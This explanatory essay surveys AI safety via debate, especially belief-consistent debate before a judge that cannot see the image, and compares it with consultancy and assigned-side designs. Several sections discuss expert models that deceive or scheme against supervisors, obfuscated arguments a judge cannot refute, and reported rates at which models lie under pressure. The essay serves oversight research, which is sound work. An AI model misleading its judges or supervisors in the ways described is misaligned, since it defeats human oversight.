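# Debate between two expert models that defend only answers they believe, before a blind judge

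## What the design is and what "blind" means

In AI safety, debate is a method for supervising AI models. Two models argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them decides which answer to accept. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while working at OpenAI, and later researchers have run it with people, language models and image-reading models as the debaters.

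In one example from *Debating for Better Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025), two vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input, were shown a photograph of a red and white boat carrying passengers along a canal. They were asked whether the blue umbrella is under the black one, and they gave different answers. These two models are the experts, or debaters. Each described the photograph in words and argued for its own answer over two rounds, with the other's earlier arguments in view. A third model, the judge, reads only text. It received the question, the two descriptions and the transcript, and had to decide. The verdict was yes. A write-up of the verdict places the blue umbrella directly below the black one at the front of the boat, although the model that wrote it had never seen the picture.

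Anyone who can see could settle the umbrella question, so the judge's blindness is an artificial handicap that stands in for a real one. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by what a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some behaviors, such as picking up a block, and can only recognize others, such as a robot's backflip. In the hard cases a person can do neither, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle to find without help. Much current training relies on people rating a model's outputs, and Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when the raters cannot tell true from false, this training produces models that merely sound truthful. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, have the same worry about systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of tasks. Researchers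 call the search for supervision that still works in these conditions scalable oversight.

In 2018 few systems could reason better than a human judge, so Irving and colleagues suggested running experiments in which the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Adhikari and Lapata's study does this. Their judge has about 32 billion parameters and their experts about 7 billion each, so the judge would probably do better than the experts on a purely verbal puzzle. It is weaker here only because it cannot see. Their preprint, *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025), described the setup as weaker models supervising stronger ones. The published version changed this to blind models supervising sighted ones, which is more exact.

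### The original game

Irving and colleagues define the simplest debate in five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks the winning agent.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each agent maximizes its own probability of winning.

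In one example, two agents debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveler's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one agent sees nothing more to say that would change the judge's mind. An agent that switches its answer midway, for example to Hawaii, should lose. The judge hears only the one line of argument that two strong opponents think decides the question, not everything relevant to Alaska and Bali.

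All of this rests on one claim, that in such a game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat its truth in any given setting as an empirical matter, but they offer a mathematical reason for hope. Replace the human judge with a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only fairly easy questions. If one agent supplies a supporting argument x, H can settle any question q whose answer is yes exactly when some x passes its check:

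∃x H(q, x)

This is the complexity class NP. Add an opponent who replies with y, and the condition becomes

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

so the first agent now needs an argument that survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With a polynomial number of turns, perfect play before a suitable judge settles any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

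For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below one million and how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the half-counts must be false, and Bob identifies a false one. Alice then splits that half, Bob again identifies a false part, and after about twenty rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, since real models do not play perfectly and human judges are not programs.

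The rules let the agents choose their answers. Irving and colleagues note that the game forces no one to lie and that both agents may argue for the same thing. But the reward depends only on winning, so an agent learns to state whichever answer it can best defend before this judge. That answer will be true only where the claim about lying holds. The designers hope that training will make the agents sincere, but the rules don't require sincerity at the start. The debate is also a training exercise, and a trained agent can stop after step 2 and simply answer. Adhikari and Lapata instead run the debate to obtain the answer. Their experts commit to their answers before it begins and receive no reward for winning.

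### The judge who saw six pixels

Language models in 2018 could not debate well enough to test the idea, so Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection. The debaters saw the whole digit. One named the true digit and the other a false one, and they took turns uncovering single non-black pixels until the judge could see four or six. The judge, a small neural network trained beforehand on randomly chosen pixels, picked whichever of the two named digits fitted the visible pixels better. OpenAI's blog post *AI safety via debate* (2018) described the judge as "blind aside from a few pixels" and the full image as a stand-in for information beyond human scale. In the post's example, the digit is a 5, but Alice claims it is a 6 and uncovers the curve at the bottom to make it look like a 6. Bob uncovers pixels at the top right, where most sixes have none,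 and the judge correctly picks 5.

The debaters were a search program that had full access to the judge and ran 10,000 simulated continuations for every move. For each image, the researchers tried all nine false digits and gave the liar the win if any of them fooled the judge. They also ran a version in which the liar named no digit in advance and won whenever the judge guessed wrong.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | After debate, liar names no digit | After debate, liar names a digit first |
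|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Much of the gain depends on making the liar commit to one answer, because a liar who can switch from an 8 to a 9 as the pixels appear is much harder to beat.

These are large improvements, but the baseline is weak because its pixels were chosen at random. *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later rerun posted on the forum LessWrong, adds a comparison with a single agent who names an answer and picks all the evidence for it. The judge there saw four of an image's 36 cells. When the experimenters trained the judge on random cells and then froze it, the single agent's answers got worse by between 3.1% and 22.8% across six sets of images as its power to select evidence grew, while answers from debate held roughly steady. When they trained the judge on the evidence that agents actually selected,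 the advantage of debate disappeared. On MNIST, a judge who saw only the cells reached 95.8% with the single agent and 92.3% with a two-turn debate. So in the pixel game, an opponent mostly protects the judge from a skilled selector of evidence when the judge hasn't learned how selectors behave.

The rerun also revealed a problem with step 2 of the original game. Under one scoring rule, both agents could name the same digit, and then neither gained anything by showing helpful cells. In those runs the judge was right about 58% of the time, slightly less often than with random cells, although the first agent's own answer was still right about nine times in ten. Holding debates only where the experts disagree avoids this problem.

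### Who chooses the answer

Irving and colleagues assigned the pixel debaters their sides, making one honest and the other a liar. They reasoned that if the honest player beats every liar, then honesty is the best strategy and a fully trained agent would adopt it. Later experiments differ in whether they assign sides and whether they include an opponent.

In **consultancy**, a single expert tries to convince the judge of one answer. Michael and colleagues introduced it as a baseline for debate. Their judge saw two possible answers to a question about a short story and talked with one expert. The researchers assigned that expert the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They meant this as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the only adviser is unreliable and no one contradicts it. Adhikari and Lapata's consultants instead argue for the answer they themselves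 gave, a variant known as open consultancy. Adhikari and Lapata ran consultancy only on questions that divided a pair of experts. On those questions, the four experts' own answers were right between 31% and 55% of the time, so a sincere consultant was wrong about as often as a randomly assigned one, or more often.

In **assigned-side debate**, researchers tell each of two experts which answer to defend, regardless of what the expert would have answered. In every debate, Michael and colleagues randomly assigned one expert the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% in consultancy. With GPT-4 as the debater, they found no difference between the two formats.

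In **belief-consistent debate**, each expert defends only the answer it gave before the debate began. If the two experts agree, there is no debate. "Belief" here means just the answer a model gives when asked without an opponent, and implies nothing about inner states. The format guarantees less than random assignment does, because both experts may be wrong on a question with four options. For such questions, Adhikari and Lapata let the judge reject both answers. They prefer the format mainly because the experts don't have to role-play. Yet they prompt each expert to support "the answer assigned to you", as they would in a debate with assigned sides. They assign each expert its own earlier answer, but the prompt doesn't mention this.

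### Two meanings of "blind"

Adhikari and Lapata call their judge blind because it cannot see the image. Elsewhere, "blind" usually means that the assessor does not know whose work is being assessed, as in blind orchestra auditions and blind journal review. A judge can be blind to the evidence, to the speakers' identity, or to both, and readers of the debate literature easily confuse the two meanings.

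Blindness to the evidence creates the oversight problem, and it comes in degrees. The pixel judge saw very little, but what it saw was certainly true because no debater could fake a pixel. The judges in the study by Michael and colleagues had not read the story, but debaters could show them verified quotations, up to about 1.8% of the text per round. The judge in the umbrella case gets no verified evidence. It can check an expert's arguments only against the two image descriptions, which the experts also wrote. This is a serious departure from the original proposal, in which Irving and colleagues held that debate works only if the revealed evidence cannot be a lie. They compared the alternative to debating a coin flip when nobody ever shows the coin. Adhikari and Lapata concede that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can lead their judge to a false conclusion.

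Hiding the experts' identities also keeps the judge from simply siding with the more accurate model. On one of Adhikari and Lapata's test sets, the expert Qwen2.5-VL answers 82.9% of the questions correctly, and another expert, Molmo-O, 70.1%. A judge who knew this could side with Qwen2.5-VL every time without reading the arguments. They do not use "blind" in this sense, but their setup largely hides the experts' identities. The judge's instructions have slots for names, which a sample transcript fills with "Debater A" and "Debater B", and the judge learns neither the experts' accuracy nor the correct answer. Style may still reveal which model is arguing. The Molmo models, for instance, can point to places in an image, and the others may not argue that way.

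Michael and colleagues imposed both kinds of blindness. Besides keeping the story from their judges, they hid participants' identities from one another until everyone had filled out a feedback form. They also withheld each round's speeches until both debaters had finished, because the dishonest debater often took longer to write and the delay could have shown the judge which one it was.

Placeholder names like "Debater A" hide which model made each argument but still show the judge which speaker said what. Judges can be less accurate without that record. In *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, some judges saw the same selected cells as others, but with the record of who had revealed them scrambled. On MNIST, in the version where the second agent only criticizes, scrambling lowered accuracy from 92.3% to 87.0% in two-turn debates and from 85.2% to 73.7% in four-turn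 ones.

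## Why let experts defend only what they believe

Besides objecting to role-playing, Adhikari and Lapata argue that assigning sides scales badly when a question has more than two candidate answers. The rest of the case comes from the logic of disagreement and from the original debate proposal. Written out in full, it has four premises:

1. When researchers assign the sides, at least one expert usually has to play a part, so the transcript may not show what that expert knows.
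2. Assigning sides works for two candidate answers and gets worse as the number of answers grows.
3. If two experts give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one of them is wrong. Debating only these questions puts the judge's effort where a verdict can correct a mistake.
4. Lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so an expert that believes the right answer should have the advantage.

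If these premises hold, a judge should learn more from a debate in which the experts believe their answers than from one in which the answers are assigned. The premises about disagreement and the number of answers are nearly matters of logic. The premises about role-playing and lying are empirical, and the one about lying applies poorly to experts who believe their answers.

### Playing a part

If both experts would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, assigning them opposite sides forces one to argue for no. If they would disagree, random assignment gives each its own answer half the time, and the other half both must argue for the answer they think is wrong. Researchers often use two copies of the same model as debaters. The copies will mostly agree, so one of them usually has to defend an answer it doesn't believe.

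Models don't reliably keep to an assigned role when it conflicts with the facts as they see them. In *When Roles Fail*, Dietrich (2026) tested a system that rates political statements by having three language models read each one from a critical, a balanced or a charitable standpoint. The charitable reader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to look for the legitimate core of each statement. It read 30 statements five times each, along with a fact-check report, and scored how factual each one was. Another model then classified the stance of the 150 texts Claude wrote. All 44 texts about statements that Claude had scored as true or plausible were charitable, as were 18 of the 35 about opinions and unverifiable claims. None of the 71 texts about statements it had scored as selectively distorted were charitable.

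That zero is less striking than it looks, because the prompt included a rule that fact-checks take priority over the role. Claude was therefore partly following instructions when it dropped the role. The scores also came from the same runs as the texts, and a model that marks a statement as distorted will probably write about it in a way that matches.

Still, debate designers worry about the same drift. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known developments in science and technology. They required each copy to argue consistently from a broad stance, for example that supersonic aircraft have never existed. They feared that without this rule, models trained to be truthful might slide toward a shared position and express it in different words. An assigned role can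 therefore fail because the expert abandons it, which leaves the judge without a real contest, or because the expert keeps to it and asserts things it would otherwise deny.

Making an expert argue for an assigned answer is especially damaging with images. If an expert sees the blue umbrella under the black one but has to argue that it isn't there, it must describe a scene it doesn't see. Adhikari and Lapata's judge gets no verified quotations that could expose the false description, so the objection to role-playing is stronger in their setting than in most of the studies they criticize.

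An expert that defends only the answer it believes can still mislead a judge by withholding evidence against that answer. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, studied teams of language models that discuss a question and then settle on a common answer. They found that models which reason before answering tended to share the evidence for their own answer and withhold the evidence against it.

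The main result of the study does favor speaking one's mind. Mansuri and colleagues compared what each agent said in the group with what it answered in a separate query, after telling it that nobody would see the reply. They describe the discussion with three rates:

- c is how often an agent that faces a contrary majority states the majority's answer instead of its own.
- a is how often an agent that gives way like this also adopts the majority's answer in private.
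- γ is the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents toward the right answer.

A small minority with the right answer grows if correction outpaces conformity, that is, if (1 − c)γ > ca. This means that c must stay below

c* = γ / (γ + a)

With a = 0.5 and γ = 0.6, for example, discussion can correct a team's wrong majority as long as agents hide their dissent less than about 55% of the time. In tests with nine models, teams gained less from discussion the further they were above their threshold, and telling agents to answer honestly increased the gain. But forcing agents in four of the models to always state their own answers improved only GPT-4o mini, because the other three had rarely hidden theirs.

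This is evidence for letting disagreement be heard, which assigned-side debate also does. It doesn't show that whoever voices the disagreement has to believe it. The threshold also disappears when each agent hears only one other, as in a debate between two experts.

### Real dissenters and devil's advocates

Psychologists have compared sincere and role-played opposition in people. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist who ran two of the best-known experiments, described them in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In the first, four people sat at a partitioned table and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in a personal injury case. Although they could award more than $525,000, everyone favored less than $150,000. The messages they received were preprogrammed. In some groups, one supposed colleague argued for a high award, using the same arguments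 whether participants understood that the colleague believed them or that the experimenter had asked the colleague to play devil's advocate.

Afterward, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who believed they had faced a real dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons for the view they already held.

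The advocate's real opinion was unknown in that experiment, which might explain the result. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) therefore compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose opinion the group didn't know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Each group discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then its members listed as many solutions as they could. Only the real dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. It made no difference whether the devil's advocate believed the assigned position.

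These experiments support belief-consistent debate less than they first seem to. Every dissenter in the second experiment, including the "authentic" one, was an accomplice typing from the same script, so the conditions differed only in what the listeners believed about the speaker. Nemeth suggests that people engage differently with someone who is acting, partly because you can't persuade an actor to change position. A judge who reads arguments from "Debater A" and "Debater B", and doesn't know who chose the sides, would have received the same input in every condition. The experiments also measured thoughts and solutions, neither of which had a right answer for a judge to find.

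*Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) offers a better parallel because people in some of its groups really disagreed. The study put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three had individually preferred the same option, while others were split into a majority and a minority. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to keep groups from looking only for information that supported their favorite option. But real dissenters bring their own reasons as well as their conviction, and this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

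People exposed to a devil's advocate still made better judgments than people who weren't, according to a 1990 research summary by Schwenk that De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite. Overall, the human research gives some support to sincere opposition, but it doesn't establish that sincere speakers make more informative arguments, which a blind judge would need.

### More than two answers

With two candidate answers, assigning one to each expert guarantees that one of them defends the right answer. With n candidates, assigning the experts two different answers at random includes the right one with probability 2/n, which is one half for four candidates and one fifth for ten.

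Experimenters get around this by using the answer key. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, a large Google DeepMind study, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) turned every multiple-choice question into a choice between the correct answer and one random wrong answer. A supervisor who doesn't already know the correct answer can't do this.

When experts choose their own answers, the two answers debated will usually be a better pair than two picked at random. Suppose two experts each get half of a set of four-option questions right, err independently, and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. When they disagree, one of them will have the right answer 75% of the time, whereas a random pair of options would include it 50% of the time.

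Letting experts choose their answers also works when there is no list of options. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used programming problems and grid puzzles, which have an enormous number of possible answers. One model proposed a solution, and a critic decided whether it agreed. The researchers could just as well have ordered the critic to attack every solution, since a solution is either correct or incorrect. The number of possible answers is therefore a good reason not to assign answers to experts, but it is no reason to avoid assigning a critic to attack whatever answer an expert has chosen.

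### What a disagreement guarantees

When two experts give different answers to a question with only one right answer, the supervisor knows, without an answer key, that at least one of them is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. With more options, both may be wrong, and then the judge hears no argument for the right answer.

Research on human groups suggests that even a dispute between wrong answers can be useful. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that no member could identify the best candidate alone. Groups whose members all started with the same wrong preference hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups that started out divided did so significantly more often, even when none of their members had initially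 preferred that candidate. They succeeded more often still when one member had. The researchers attribute the benefit of disagreement mainly to more intense discussion.

Those groups, however, could combine what they knew and move to a new answer. Language models can do this too when the rules allow it. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, discussed questions about cause and effect and could accept each other's answers. When they disagreed at first, they corrected wrong answers far more often than they abandoned right ones. Adhikari and Lapata's experts have to keep defending the answer they started with, and their judge can't see the picture, so it can't use it to find a third answer.

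A harder problem is that the experts can agree on a wrong answer, since models trained on similar data may well share misconceptions. In a belief-consistent design, these shared errors go unexamined. The claim that the design puts the judge's effort where a verdict can change the outcome is therefore partly circular, because a verdict can't change the outcome elsewhere only because the design provides nobody to argue the other side. That may be acceptable to a supervisor who wants more right answers with little effort. But a supervisor looking for systematic errors, or for two copies of one model giving the same false answer, would be skipping the questions that matter most.

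### When nobody is lying

Irving and colleagues' claim about lying doesn't obviously cover two sincere experts, because neither of them lies. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out that experimenters usually treat lying as defending an incorrect answer, although a liar must also believe the answer is false. They argue that a debater who sincerely believes a wrong answer could defend it as effectively as an opponent defends the right one, which would undermine the premise of debate.

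How much damage this does depends on why truth is supposed to have an advantage. One possible reason is that a liar has to invent a consistent story and may do it badly. A sincere expert with a wrong answer doesn't have that difficulty. Another possible reason is that a false claim conflicts with other facts, and an opponent can look for the conflict. That is still true when the expert is sincere. In the example of counting primes, Bob can expose an honest miscalculation as easily as a lie.

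Belief-consistent debate may give up an advantage of assigning sides. Carro and colleagues found that, on questions without a right answer, models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held. If that carries over to factual questions, then in an assigned-side debate between models that know the truth, the model defending the wrong answer will be less persuasive. Belief-consistent debate removes that disadvantage, because a model defends a wrong answer only if it believes it.

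The judge can't rely on confidence to identify the mistaken expert. The models in *CRAwDAD* were generally as confident in their incorrect answers as in their correct ones. Adhikari and Lapata concede that a model that follows the rules of debate and defends its answer "can still be deceiving and plainly wrong".

Some false claims are also hard to refute. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper on debate rules, describes a major obstacle called the obfuscated arguments problem, in which one debater can efficiently produce a dishonest argument that the opponent can't efficiently refute. For example, the argument might be a long chain of plausible steps with a flaw that neither side can locate in the time available. A sincere expert could produce such an argument by accident. The umbrella debate has a cruder version of this problem, because the judge can't check either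 expert's description of the picture.

Wrong positions may also sometimes be more persuasive than right ones. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had panels of language-model judges deliberate after reading a debate. In non-diverse panels, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority switched to the right one, even when the correct minority had been more confident. In diverse panels, the effect reversed. The judges were persuading one another, so the result doesn't transfer directly to experts arguing before a judge. But it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the correct answer will win whenever everyone argues for their own.

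### The case for assigned sides

So far the experts have been honest, if sometimes mistaken, but the rules of belief-consistent debate can't ensure honesty. They require only that an expert's arguments match its earlier answer, so a deceptive model can give a false answer at the start and then defend it consistently. The judge can't tell it apart from a model that has made an honest mistake. If the models in an experiment happen to be honest, the researchers may never find out how their judge performs with a dishonest one.

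Assigned sides provide that test. Kenton and colleagues had their consultants argue for the correct answer and, separately, for the incorrect one on every question. Like Michael and colleagues, they wanted to simulate the worst case of training on human ratings. Assigning sides produces a defender of the wrong answer even on easy questions, where an honest expert would hardly ever defend it. The simulation is imperfect because a model told to lie may do it less skillfully than one with its own reasons to deceive, and may drop the role altogether, as in Dietrich's tests. A judge fooled by an assigned liar has clearly failed, though passing this test doesn't necessarily show that a judge can catch a determined liar.

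Assigned sides also make results easier to compare, as a researcher who had used them in debate and consultancy experiments explained in a reply to the post *Open consultancy*. If the expert is right 90% of the time and the judge knows it, the judge can score 90% by accepting every answer, without supervising anything. When the expert is assigned the right answer exactly half the time, the judge can score above 50% only by learning from the arguments or using prior knowledge. The researcher added that nobody intended consultancy with randomly assigned sides as a practical way to get answers.

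As a baseline, though, consultancy with assigned answers makes debate look good. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this baseline is probably easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky and colleagues call this "forced false advocacy" and let their consultants defend their own solutions instead. Researchers have good reason to assign answers when they want to stress-test a judge, but they should let the expert choose its answer when they want to know whether adding an opponent improves on simply asking that expert.

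Debates can inform people even when the debaters argue assigned sides rather than what they believe. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 study, human judges were right 41.3% of the time before reading such a debate and 57.6% afterward, while consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

Kenton and colleagues also tried a compromise called open debate. One expert defends the answer it chooses, and its opponent must defend the other. The opponent therefore argues against every chosen answer, even one that a second honest expert would have accepted. When the chosen answer was wrong, judges agreed with it less often than in open consultancy.

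### Letting an untrusted expert choose

Must a supervisor trust an expert before letting it pick its own side? Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that this isn't necessary. Roger considers an expert that knows more than the judge and may be scheming against its supervisors. Taking the choice away from such an expert seems natural. Roger proposes to leave it the choice and train it as follows:

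1. The expert picks a side.
2. It writes a justification for that side.
3. The judge estimates how likely the side is to be correct, and this estimate becomes the expert's reward.

After training, the supervisor accepts whichever side the expert picks. In the open consultancy that Adhikari and Lapata run, and in ordinary coin-toss consultancy, the judge makes the final decision.

Let c_c stand for how convincing the expert's best case for the correct answer is, and c_i for how convincing its best case for the incorrect answer is. An expert that knows both numbers and wants the reward will pick the correct answer if

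c_c > c_i

Ordinary consultancy needs the same condition just to do better than chance. To be right every time, it also needs a judge who knows how convincing a correct answer should sound. Roger finds that the coin toss has an advantage only when the judge can't tell good justifications from bad or prefers the bad ones. If c_c = c_i, a hostile expert can choose the wrong answer every time, while the coin toss is right half the time. But Roger replies that a supervisor who knew this about the judge should decide at random instead of consulting an AI.

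More surprisingly, Roger argues that open consultancy can sometimes beat debate, and offers three simplified cases.

In the first case, the judge is noisy. The correct answer's convincingness has mean ε and the incorrect answer's has mean −ε, both with a standard deviation σ much larger than ε. Debate compares one draw of each, so noise decides most verdicts. If ε is a tenth of σ, debate is right only about 56% of the time. The open consultant can't predict the noise, so it does best by always arguing for the answer that is more convincing on average, which is the correct one.

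In the next case, the judge reads only Spanish, but nearly all the relevant quotations are in other languages. The expert doesn't know this. In debate, the judge answers correctly when the decisive quotation is in Spanish and guesses otherwise, so accuracy is close to 50%. The open consultant does best by always choosing the correct side, in case the judge can read the quotation.

In the last case, the expert has to do a long calculation to find the answer. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to calculate honestly, because half the time the result will help the opponent. An open consultant can do the calculation first and then argue for the answer it gets.

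Akbir Khan, a debate researcher who had commented on a draft, objected that how convincing an argument is depends on the judge and the rules. Khan could write plausible arguments that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert who saw only one might accept it, whichever it was. A judge who sees both has to compare them and choose. The condition c_c > c_i might therefore hold in debate and fail in consultancy. If it fails, free choice lets a scheming expert give the wrong answer at every opportunity. The case of the noisy judge explicitly assumes that putting the two justifications side by side changes nothing, and Khan thinks this assumes away the whole point of debate.

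Roger accepted that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very smart AIs, largely because interactions between arguments often matter, but thought only experiments could show when debate starts to work better. Roger also agreed with the researcher who had explained the coin toss that a debater trained on its wins would learn to choose its answer too, and could defend it against the answer with the next-best chance of winning. Debate would then share the benefits of open consultancy, and nobody would have to assign sides on a question with many options.

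Roger's argument supports letting experts choose which answer to defend, but for a different reason from Adhikari and Lapata's. They let an expert choose so that it will argue for what it believes. Roger's expert argues for whichever answer it can best persuade the judge to accept, and its beliefs matter only insofar as they help it predict the judge. The protection against a misleading expert comes entirely from training it against a judge who finds true answers easier to believe. Adhikari and Lapata's experts have had no such training before they debate, so the argument gives no reason to think their judge is protected from an expert that tries to mislead it.

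Even with training, the method works only if c_c > c_i. In Kenton and colleagues' tests, where the consultants also lacked this kind of training, judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right or the wrong answer. On average, that is close to c_c = c_i, the case in which a hostile expert can do as it likes.

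## Establishing what a model believes, and whether belief makes it more convincing

Restricting experts to answers they believe requires a way to find out what they believe. Economists who want a person's honest opinion offer bets or pay for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this fails with a language model, which can't receive the money and might not care about it. Researchers therefore mostly ask the model and decide how much to trust the reply. They differ in how often they ask, how many wordings they use, and what they do when the replies conflict.

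### One answer from each expert

Adhikari and Lapata take only one answer from each expert. But a language model's output is usually partly random, so a single answer may be due to chance.

Suppose a model gives answer A to some question with probability 0.6 and answer B otherwise. If a researcher runs it twice, independently, the two runs disagree

2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%

of the time. A researcher who treated the runs as two experts would hold a debate on this question almost half the time, even though no two views exist. The same thing can happen with two different models. If one answers A 90% of the time and the other 60% of the time, both lean toward A, yet their single answers differ 42% of the time.

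Researchers can turn off the randomness in how a model answers, so that two copies always agree. But then a model that favors one answer over another by 51 to 49 looks as certain as one that favors it by 99 to 1.

One of Adhikari and Lapata's sample debates suggests that a model can defend an answer without a settled view of the evidence. Two Molmo models argued about whether New Jersey or Georgia has more hospital beds per million people, using a map on which darker states have more. In the first round, each model described the other's state as darker, which contradicted its own answer. In the second round, both reversed their descriptions but kept their answers.

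### Repeating the question

In their 2025 study of persuasiveness, Carro and colleagues asked each model every question five times and took the most common answer as its belief. This removes most of the noise when a model leans strongly one way, but very little when it leans weakly:

| Model's chance of answering A | Two single answers differ | Two majority answers, each from five runs, differ | All five runs agree |
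|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 48% | 43% | 9% |
| 0.75 | 38% | 19% | 24% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 2% | 59% |

How the five answers split matters as well as which one wins. If researchers accepted only unanimous answers, two sets of five runs from a model that favors one answer 60 to 40 would produce a false disagreement less than 0.2% of the time. But researchers would also throw out 41% of the questions on which a model favors one answer 90 to 10.

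Carro and colleagues measure the split with entropy, which is zero when all the answers agree and rises as they spread out. If p_k is the share of runs that gave answer k, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

For five runs, this gives:

- 5–0: H = 0
- 4–1: H = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.50
- 3–2: H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) = 0.67

They also counted refusals to take a side as a third kind of answer, so the highest possible value is ln 3, or about 1.10.

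Their four models averaged between 0.011 and 0.021 over six runs per question. These averages suggest near-perfect consistency, but they appear to cover only the questions that passed a separate consistency check. GPT-4o's average of 0.0124, for example, is what it would get by giving the same answer in all six runs on 141 of the 145 remaining questions, and in five of the six runs on the other four. The averages are therefore little help in judging how settled the models were on the questions the researchers dropped.

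### Changing the wording

For that consistency check, Carro and colleagues reworded all 300 of their original questions and dropped any on which at least one of the four models changed its answer, which left 145. Because one model's change was enough to drop a question, each model could have been stable on about 83% of the questions if the models changed their answers independently.

Repeating a single prompt can't detect sensitivity to wording. A model might always answer A to one wording and B to another, so that its entropy is zero for each wording. The entropy measure comes from *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* by Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), who also calculated it across wordings to catch such cases. This model would score 0.69 on that version. They asked about each moral scenario in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the two options. Carro and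 colleagues borrowed the term for the measure across wordings, "marginal action entropy", but calculated it from repetitions of a single prompt, so only their paraphrase check guards against sensitivity to wording.

A stricter method is to also ask about things that follow from the belief. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) asked a model a neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no matters, added two indirect questions. If the replies conflicted or the model didn't know, they recorded "no belief". A debate could use the same category to excuse an expert that has no view to defend. Adhikari and Lapata's procedure lacks this category, so any answer counts as a belief.

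Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether it makes sense to speak of a belief behind a model's varied answers at all. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For each case, they used 16 prompts that asked for probabilities, decisions or bets. They then tried to explain all 16 replies with a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

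logit Pr(yes | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z)

where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). In words, a stronger belief makes a yes more likely, and each prompt has its own threshold.

For the most capable models, one number was enough to predict replies to prompts the researchers had held back. Its accuracy in predicting which of two cases would get the higher reply was usually 80% to 95%. Asking the best models for a probability once gave over 90% of this predictive power. Weaker models were much less coherent. For instance, they often required a higher probability to place a bet than to make an equivalent decision.

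This gives some support to asking a strong model once, especially for a probability, which separates a lean of 55% from one of 95%. It supports Adhikari and Lapata's method less, because their experts are small models, closer to the weak end of Smolin and Wilder's range.

Even a coherent model may reach different beliefs on different occasions. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five separate times, and asked for a probability several times after each round of reasoning. About half the variation in the reported probabilities came from differences between the rounds. If researchers collect an answer in one conversation and open the debate in another, the expert may have to defend a conclusion that its new reasoning wouldn't have reached. Including the original reasoning in the debate conversation would reduce this risk.

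### When a model misreports its view

Repeated sampling can't expose a model that consistently misreports what it believes. Such a model would have zero entropy and pass every paraphrase check.

Ren and colleagues found that models contradict their own answers. They established each model's belief with neutral questions, then put the model in a situation that rewarded a false statement. Ten leading models from early 2025 lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of cases. But the method relies on models answering honestly when they aren't under pressure to lie. If a model is trying to mislead its supervisors, its answers to the neutral questions may be false too.

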